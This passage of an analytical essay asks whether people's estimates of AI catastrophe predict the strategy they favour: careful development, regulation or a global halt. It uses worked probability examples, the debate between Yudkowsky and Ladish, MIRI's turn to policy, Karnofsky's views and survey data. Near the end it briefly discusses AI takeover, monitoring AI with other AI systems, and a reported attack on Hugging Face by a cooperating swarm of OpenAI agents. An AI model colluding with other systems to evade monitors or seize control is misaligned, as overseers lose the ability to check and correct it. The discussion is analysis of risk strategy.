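| Weak campaign for a halt | +5 points in the hard world | 3 points |
| Strong campaign for a halt | +15 points in the hard world | 9 points |

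The effects of the campaigns already account for the chance of failure. If a halt would raise survival in the hard world by 50 points, a campaign with a 10 percent chance of achieving a halt adds 5 points, and a campaign with a 30 percent chance adds 15. The campaign must add more than 10 points to do better than careful work, and she can't determine whether it can from an estimate of 74 percent.

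A higher estimate of catastrophe can make a halt more attractive. If she gave the easy, middling and hard worlds probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 percent, her catastrophe estimate would be about 86 percent, and the campaign would need to add only 3.75 points in the hard world to match careful work. But this is because the hard world is now more likely relative to the middling one, and people with very different catastrophe estimates can have the same ratio between the two.

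For example, her neighbour gives the three worlds 70, 10 and 20 percent. His catastrophe estimate is about 25 percent, but he too thinks the hard world is twice as likely as the middling one. For him, careful work gains 2 points and the strong campaign gains 3, so he ranks them as she does. But his gains are only a third as large as hers, so the losses from a delay could more easily change his mind.

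Most real actions affect more than one world. A halt would also give researchers more time in the middling world. If the weak campaign added 10 points to survival there as well as 5 in the hard world, it would add 6 points overall, the same as careful work. A campaign might also do harm in the middling world, perhaps by causing cautious developers to lose their lead. The strong campaign still does better than careful work as long as it lowers survival there by less than 10 points.

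### Betting on a single favourable case

Now suppose that someone proposes a scheme that can work only if a certain theory about how AI systems acquire goals is true. The theory has a 5 percent chance of being true, and if it is, the scheme adds 30 points to the chance of survival. But the scheme also takes researchers and money away from other work, which lowers survival in the middling world by 5 points. Overall, the gain is

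0.05 × 30 − 0.30 × 5 = 0

The scheme achieves nothing on average. But someone who acts as if the theory were true will count only the 30-point gain, which looks better than the 20 points from careful work or the 15 from a strong campaign. People usually misuse the idea of outs in this way, by dropping a world from the comparison even though their choice makes a difference there.

The Magic player can ignore the cards that won't save her because she has already lost if she draws them. Someone with a 26 percent chance of survival still has something to lose. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe think they have less to lose, so they will find gambles more attractive. If they are too pessimistic, those gambles may destroy chances of survival that they didn't believe existed.

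Wizards of the Coast also advises a losing player who can't identify her outs to complicate the game, because an unexpected turn can only help someone who is going to lose anyway. This advice doesn't carry over well to the middling world, where people have an even chance and an unexpected turn could just as easily hurt them.

A game also gives the winner no extra credit for sacrificing less. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that in many games the worst win is better than the best loss, which may not be true in life. A drastic action that raised the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might be worth a great deal of suffering, but one that raised it by only 0.02 points might not be, even if nobody knew of a better option. Someone who thought only about winning would take the action in both cases.

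### Log odds and the logistic curve

Yudkowsky's proposal was partly an answer to a problem of motivation. If the chance of survival is tiny, even doubling it seems to achieve nothing. In a passage Ladish quotes, Yudkowsky writes that doubling "will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim instead for dignity, which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. A 50 percent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. One additional bit raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 67 percent, or from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

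If we plot the chance of survival against log odds, we get an S-shaped line called the logistic curve. It is almost flat near 0 and 100 percent and steepest at 50 percent. If the chance of survival is p, the slope is

p × (1 − p)

If the probability of survival is p, a small push of fixed size in log odds raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0099 at 1 percent, so the same push raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 percent. At 99 percent, the push has as little effect as at 1 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50 percent, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

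Thinking in log odds can help people with very different estimates of the risk agree on how much a piece of research has achieved. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a major breakthrough in understanding what AI models know. It might lower his own estimate of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98. The first drop is ten percentage points and the second is one, but in log odds they are about 1.2 bits and 1 bit. Another commenter compared the two men to plane crash survivors who disagree about how far away the shore is but can still agree on its direction and on how far they have swum.

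The commenter who imagined the breakthrough also described when equal progress changes the log odds by the same amount. Suppose that alignment research succeeds if its quality passes some threshold, that the quality researchers may reach follows a logistic distribution, and that more work shifts this distribution upward. Then each unit of improvement adds the same number of bits to the log odds of success, wherever the threshold is. Nobody knows whether alignment works like this. If a problem can't be solved without one missing idea, work on it might show no progress until someone finds that idea.

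Log odds measure progress toward survival, but they are a poor guide to its value. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent saves far fewer people, on average, than raising it from 50 to 67 percent, though each adds about one bit of log odds. In a comment on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader suggested that playing to outs, unlike the log odds approach, may fit the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

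The three worlds show how this could happen. Raising survival in the hard world from 2 to 4 percent adds about one bit of log odds there, or 0.62 bits after weighting by that world's probability. Raising survival in the middling world from 50 to 65 percent adds 0.89 bits, or 0.27 after weighting. Someone who averaged log odds across the worlds would therefore choose the improvement in the hard world, even though it raises the overall chance of survival by only 1.2 percentage points and the other raises it by 4.5. She can avoid this mistake by working out the overall chance of survival before converting it to log odds.

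An overall estimate can also overstate how much a small push would achieve. If every world had a 26.2 percent chance of survival, the slope of the curve would be about 0.19. But she thinks she may be at any of three points on the curve, and the average slope across them is only 0.087. About 86 percent of that comes from the middling world, so a push of the same small size in every world does most of its good there, even though the hard world is twice as likely.

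A halt is the better choice only if it multiplies the odds of survival in the hard world by much more than careful work does in the middling one. Careful work that raises the chance of survival from 50 to 70 percent multiplies the odds by 2.3, while a campaign that raises it from 2 to 17 percent multiplies them by 10. An effect that large isn't absurd, because a halt would stop people from building the dangerous system, while careful work tries to make that system safe. But a slightly better law or a slightly longer delay would not have such an effect.

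### Yudkowsky's case against convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky expected some readers to conclude that they should act as if their own clever scheme would work, since everyone would die otherwise. He rejected this partly because people who start to reason in this way seldom stop at one assumption. They meet another discouraging fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it is false. With three independent assumptions that each have a 30 percent chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of

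0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

and ignoring the other 97.3 percent. Yudkowsky thought that even if the argument were valid, it could justify only one such assumption in a person's whole life, and that people who rely on it usually don't keep count.

He also thought that people greatly overestimate their schemes' chances of success. In a complicated and untested field, he wrote, a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working will actually have no chance. Even a plan he judged certain to succeed might have only a 50 percent chance. These figures are rules of thumb, but a much smaller error would matter. If the theory behind the earlier gamble has a 2 percent chance of being true instead of 5 percent, the scheme lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points.

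His alternative was to prepare for good luck without assuming what form it would take. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because people had faced the facts, kept improving their position, and were ready when something turned out to be easier than they had thought. MIRI quotes a similar remark from late 2021. In it, he hoped for a miracle that would violate some part of his model of the world and proposed to "try to prepare for that unknown miracle". This approach also means acting for the worlds where action can matter, but the best preparation is whatever would help in many of them, such as a better understanding of AI, skilled people, and a reputation for honesty.

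Yudkowsky added that extreme or unethical acts would not save the world in practice. If people who worry about AI lied about how much hope there was, nobody would have reason to believe them when an opportunity appeared and they needed to coordinate.

Ladish agreed that people shouldn't live in an imaginary world, but he distinguished comfortable assumptions from things that must go right if anyone is to survive. A successful plan will probably have several parts, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to come together in time. In the last example, suppose the three conditions are parts of a plan and someone can raise the chance of one of them from 30 to 40 percent. The plan's chance of success rises from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. Adding 0.9 percentage points may be a good use of one person's time, but it would be a mistake to assume the other two parts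 will succeed and conclude that the work adds 10.

### Outs that nobody can identify

Joe Collman, a commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought that the phrase "play to your outs" needed a loud warning, because people working on AI don't know what their outs are, whereas a Magic player knows which cards are in her deck. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be only a small proportion of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs she knows could ruin others she never noticed, for example by damaging relations between AI researchers and governments just before the two needed to cooperate. Another commenter concluded that if the real advice is to learn more about the situation first, people should drop the phrase.

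Ladish replied that finding outs is very hard but is the same task as increasing dignity. He admitted that he knew of no outs at the time. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would find one. He worried more that people would mistake a hopeless plan for an out than that they would overlook better ones. But he thought Yudkowsky's constant criticism discouraged people from making plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that it had hurt their motivation.

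Collman largely accepted this but argued that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. A post that inspires many sensible people and a few reckless ones could therefore still do harm. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but suggested that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack killed people despite being clumsy.

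Even sensible people can get in each other's way. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". Suppose two groups each have a gamble that raises the chance of survival by 30 points in its own 5 percent case and lowers it by 3 points in the middling world. Either gamble alone would raise the overall chance by 0.6 points. But if one group tries to win the race and the other tries to stop it, each might halve the other's 30-point gain. Together they would then lower the overall chance by 0.3 points, although each group could correctly say that its plan would have helped on its own.

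Ladish told this reader that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, which he thought was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. If he is right, encouraging people to make plans is valuable, but it doesn't stop the plans from conflicting. People would also have to tell one another what they intend to do and sometimes give up a plan they like.

Another commenter defended dignity as a practical guide for people who can't see any way to survive. When every plan seems to have almost no chance of working, it is hard to compare plans by estimating probabilities, but it may be easier to judge which is saner and more serious. He compared this to tidying a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

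### Success without dignity

Yudkowsky and Ladish both assume that humanity is very likely doomed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, disputes this. In an essay on what he calls "success without dignity", he argued that humanity has a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

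He thinks that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy, though it might also be extremely hard. Fairly simple measures could help, such as training some AI systems to find signs of danger in others, or testing models intensively for bad behaviour. People could then put large numbers of aligned systems to work on further alignment research, on measuring the risks, and on persuading governments to act. If safe systems greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, they could help to maintain that majority.

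He expects the process to look messy up close, with many good measures left undone and none fully reliable. But he compares it to a bed net with holes, which can still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky considers three objections: AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly, it might be impossible to build human-level AI without giving it dangerous ambitions, and a few dangerous systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. He finds each plausible but less than 50 percent likely. Those odds are still compatible with considerable pessimism. If each objection independently had a 40 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were false would be only about 22 percent.

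Karnofsky thinks humanity is on the steeper part of the logistic curve, where many ordinary improvements can help, including better security, clearer communication and a good reputation with regulators. If only a miracle could save humanity, it would make sense to concentrate instead on gaining time and supporting brilliant people with unusual ideas.

In the example, this means moving probability from the hard world to the middling one. Suppose the easy, middling and hard worlds have probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent, with the same chances of survival as before. The overall chance of survival is then about 50 percent. Careful work adds 12 percentage points to it and the strong campaign for a halt adds only 3, which reverses their earlier order.

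Karnofsky's own odds were about this good in July 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, reports that Karnofsky saw a roughly 50 percent chance of things going well even if the world remained reckless. Karnofsky also rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says he was disappointed that even fairly moderate attempts to regulate AI had met intense hostility and failed. He had still become more hopeful, because AI had not raced past human ability as some people had predicted it would, and researchers had had about two and a half years to study systems that were capable enough to be informative but not yet capable enough to take over.

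He also saw little reason why training on short, well-defined tasks would teach AI to seek power, though he expected tasks to become longer. If an AI did want to take over, he thought monitoring by several other AI systems, combined with even a partly effective way to inspect its internals, would leave it almost no chance of succeeding.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that last point, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together. If monitoring systems cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch, adding more of them won't help much. But the attack was also a warning before a catastrophe, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Karnofsky's argument depends on people getting such warnings and learning from them in time.

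Wiblin objected that humanity faces a series of dangers, so solving alignment might still leave it exposed to human power grabs and other disasters. Karnofsky replied that human-level AI systems could help with all of these dangers, and that a few months of their work could produce far more alignment research than people have ever done. He is not a neutral judge of how well a careful developer can do, because he is married to Anthropic's president, which according to Wiblin gives him a large financial stake in the company.

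### How MIRI moved from research to policy

MIRI has changed its mind several times about which actions could still lead to a good outcome. According to its January 2024 strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In his later view, the original plan would have brought the catastrophe closer.

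From 2013, MIRI concentrated on technical research. It first studied the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a new set of engineering projects. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". MIRI still had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. A person who expected catastrophe and thought governments would never listen had good reason to work on alignment.

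In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded better to its warnings than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking the participants for their p(doom). MIRI wrote that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

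This is a valid case of playing to outs, because MIRI compared the chances of several unlikely plans and chose the best. MIRI had already been extremely pessimistic while it was doing technical research, and when it turned to policy, it said that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year before, so its level of pessimism doesn't explain the change. Its outlook had improved slightly because governments might act, and that was also why it moved toward a halt.

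Suppose that in the hard world, MIRI would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival by doing research and 1 by campaigning. If bad news about alignment and good news about politics change those figures to 1 and 3, MIRI should switch to campaigning, even if it thinks the hard world is as likely as before.

MIRI has kept to the new strategy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described it as more pessimistic about alignment and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. A year later, MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had seen interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares, and said it planned to hire more staff and try more ways to alert the public. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers by its technical governance team. More people have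 now heard the argument, but no government has yet agreed to a halt.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, shared many of the organization's concerns but drew different conclusions, which she recorded in a footnote to its 2024 update. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, especially research that could support safety standards. She expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

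A commenter on the update wanted more people to look for original approaches to alignment. He guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop one, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists had spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If alignment is like this, it may look hopeless until shortly before someone solves it. This argument for research rests on the same point Collman made about unknown outs.

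Another commenter worried that if MIRI had told everyone alignment was extremely hard, even apparent progress on it could destroy MIRI's credibility and leave it unable to warn people about other dangers. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that MIRI didn't rest its whole case on the difficulty of alignment, and that it should say what it believed in any case. But he was comfortable assuming that researchers wouldn't solve alignment in time, and said that without that assumption he would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention.

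## Whether people's estimates match the strategies they support

MIRI turned from research to campaigning without becoming more pessimistic, so its risk estimate alone didn't determine its strategy. To learn how common this is, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate the baseline risk and to choose among a global halt, careful development and ordinary regulation. No published survey appears to have done so. Several have asked about both risk and policy, but each either didn't ask about a probability or didn't separate the three strategies.

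### AI researchers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. He asked when "we should build AGI", which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. To measure their view of the risk, he asked how much they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

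People who took the risk more seriously wanted AGI later, and Field calls this one of the strongest correlations in his data. Beliefs about control followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

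The common claim predicts this direction. But someone who answers "eventually, but not soon" might want a treaty or might want careful companies to take their time. Field measured agreement rather than probability, so his results can't show whether people change strategy at any particular probability.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked for probabilities and also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. The paper's main results give the answers on risk and on speed separately, but the totals still provide some information about how they overlap.

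About 58 percent of the researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction. About 65 percent didn't want AI progress to slow down. These shares add up to 123 percent, so if they hold for the same set of researchers, at least 23 percent saw that much risk and still didn't want a slowdown.

That is compatible with the common claim that moderate risk goes with careful development rather than a halt. The claim fits less well with the 70 percent who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 percent wanted this even though they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, so some of them may have been thinking of ordinary reliability.

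In the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more, according to Portfolio. Since about three quarters gave less than 25 percent, surveys of this population can test the claim for low and moderate estimates but probably include few people with very high ones.

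The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Only 29 percent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be bad. If both reports concern the same survey, at least a fifth of these researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI without expecting its long-run effect to be bad. They may think that a smaller chance of disaster is enough reason to slow or stop.

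### Estimates and acceptable limits

People differ greatly in how much catastrophic risk they would accept. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom work or have worked for the American government. They asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI.

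About 35 percent set the limit on acceptable risk below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Two practitioners who put the risk at 5 percent could therefore disagree about whether it is worth taking.

Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 25 placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit for acceptable risk, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. This is the most direct comparison anyone has made between individuals' estimates and what they think should follow from them. But it doesn't show which strategy they support, because a person who finds the risk unacceptable might want a halt, better testing or stricter rules.

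Asked how they would balance speed against safety, 38 percent of the practitioners chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. These preferences seem at first not to match their risk estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 percent judged the risk to be at or above their own threshold, nearly twice the share who favoured safety.

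The 61 percent, however, represents 34 of the 56 people who answered both questions, or 31 percent of the whole sample. About the same share of the sample favoured safety, but the two groups might be almost identical or might hardly overlap. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey.

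### The public

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population. They measured perceived risk by combining responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They compared this measure with support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of AI, including AI smarter than humans.

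Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. These are strong relations for opinion data, and they persisted after the researchers allowed for age, politics, income, familiarity with AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself.

People didn't need to expect extinction to support a ban. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, Americans' average answer was 3.9 for the statement that AI is likely to cause extinction and 4.7 for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. On average, they slightly favored a ban without being nearly certain of catastrophe, though people commonly claim that only near-certainty justifies a halt.

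People's beliefs and personal behaviour can also diverge. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks why people who hold such a belief carry on as before. One answer is that giving up a chatbot means losing something useful while hardly changing the risk, so a person could keep using one and vote for a ban without contradiction.

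### Named people

Public figures often state both an estimate and a strategy, so their views are easier to compare, although they aren't a representative sample.

| Who | When | Estimate and conditions | Strategy | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Listed in 2025 | More than 95% | A global halt under a treaty | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 70%: extinction or something close to it, on the current path | A US–China deal to slow down and later pause | gcoleman86 |
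| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | July 2025 | About 50% that things go well, even if the world stays reckless | Careful development, with many moderate safety measures | Wiblin |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10%: AI kills all humans within a decade | Careful development, judging by his job | Harford |
| Nora Belrose, AI researcher | 2023 | About 1%: catastrophic AI takeover | No pause; continued alignment research on new models | *AI is easy to control* |

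People with lower estimates generally support less restrictive strategies, as is commonly claimed, but the pattern does not hold among people whose estimates are close together. Kokotajlo and Karnofsky both think a reckless world would have a large chance of disaster, yet Kokotajlo left OpenAI and wants governments to control the pace of AI development, while Karnofsky joined a frontier company. The 20-point difference between their estimates matters less than Karnofsky's belief that fairly simple safety measures could work. Among people with low estimates, Belrose opposed a pause, while the reviewer who estimated 2.6 percent wanted the world to do much more about the risk.

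Hubinger stated his estimate just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon gave no percentage, but wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times reports that he thinks Anthropic understands the stakes but is locked in a race to get there first. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his warning prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. Many people with the same fear have therefore stayed in the kind of job Coxon thought he had to leave.

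People can also change their strategy because the danger seems closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. His overall estimate could have stayed at 50 percent while more of the risk moved into the next few years, which would leave less time for any strategy that needs long preparation. Amodei also explained his call for a slower pace by what AI could now do and what researchers could learn from it, rather than by a higher p(doom).

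The estimates themselves are less firm than a table suggests. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at about 50 percent, whereas Scribner gives 10 to 20 percent. The result of comparing Hinton with anyone else in the moderate band could therefore depend on which list one uses.

### Why people with similar estimates disagree

Doubts about whether a halt is feasible explain some of the disagreement. Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust in government comes close to measuring these doubts, because two of its three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With other factors held equal, people who scored higher on it supported bans more, but the effect was only about a fifth as large as the effect of perceived risk. This result may understate how much feasibility matters to specialists, who have thought harder about what China or a rival company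 would do. The measure also concerns regulation in general, which is much easier to achieve than a verified global halt.

AI Impacts told researchers to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed part of the feasibility problem, because cautious developers would not fall behind. Researchers still split almost evenly between faster and slower progress, and at least 23 percent put the risk at 5 percent or more but didn't want a slowdown. Concern about reckless competitors can't fully explain their answers. They may have valued AI's benefits highly or doubted that extra time would make it safer, but the survey can't distinguish these reasons.

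Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closer to isolating how much respondents value AI's benefits, because they asked what level of risk was acceptable as well as how large the risk was. But someone who would accept a risk of up to 20 percent could have great hopes for AI or a great fear of what China would do with it. In written comments, some practitioners emphasised winning the competition, while others wanted arms control even if it meant giving up some capability.

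Employment is harder to assess. In Field's survey, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.6 on a five-point scale among people in industry, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and Field had recruited many of them through a safety fellowship, so their average is especially uncertain.

A job could change what people believe, but people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Those who think AI is harmless may not be drawn to frontier companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company researchers, who are closer to building such systems, were more inclined than the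 academics to expect automation to lead to explosive growth. Employees may also have a financial reason to favour careful development over a halt, but Coxon's resignation shows that they don't always act on it.

Finally, people may choose a strategy first and then adjust their estimate to fit it. Someone who has spent ten years at an AI company might be more comfortable with an estimate of 10 percent than 60, and a campaigner for a halt might be the opposite. A correlation between estimates and strategies wouldn't show which came first.

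Some of the adjustment is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A supporter of a halt who becomes more confident that it will succeed should likewise lower her overall estimate of the risk.

In a short-term study, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, ranging from a vivid account of coming superintelligence to a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed participants' beliefs much. He concludes that people have fairly stable worldviews, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. If he is right, a person's worldview may shape both their estimate of catastrophic risk and their preferred timing for AI development, without either causing the other.

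The talk at Harvard had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. The hour-long talk could have raised each answer separately, or the audience could have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Supporters of all three strategies could also agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

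A better test would be to survey the same AI researchers repeatedly over several years, asking for their baseline risk, the chance that a halt would succeed, the harm they expect from delay and the strategy they support. If those who joined or left frontier companies usually changed their estimates before they moved, that would suggest that their beliefs were guiding their careers. Estimates that changed only after the move would look more like justifications for it.
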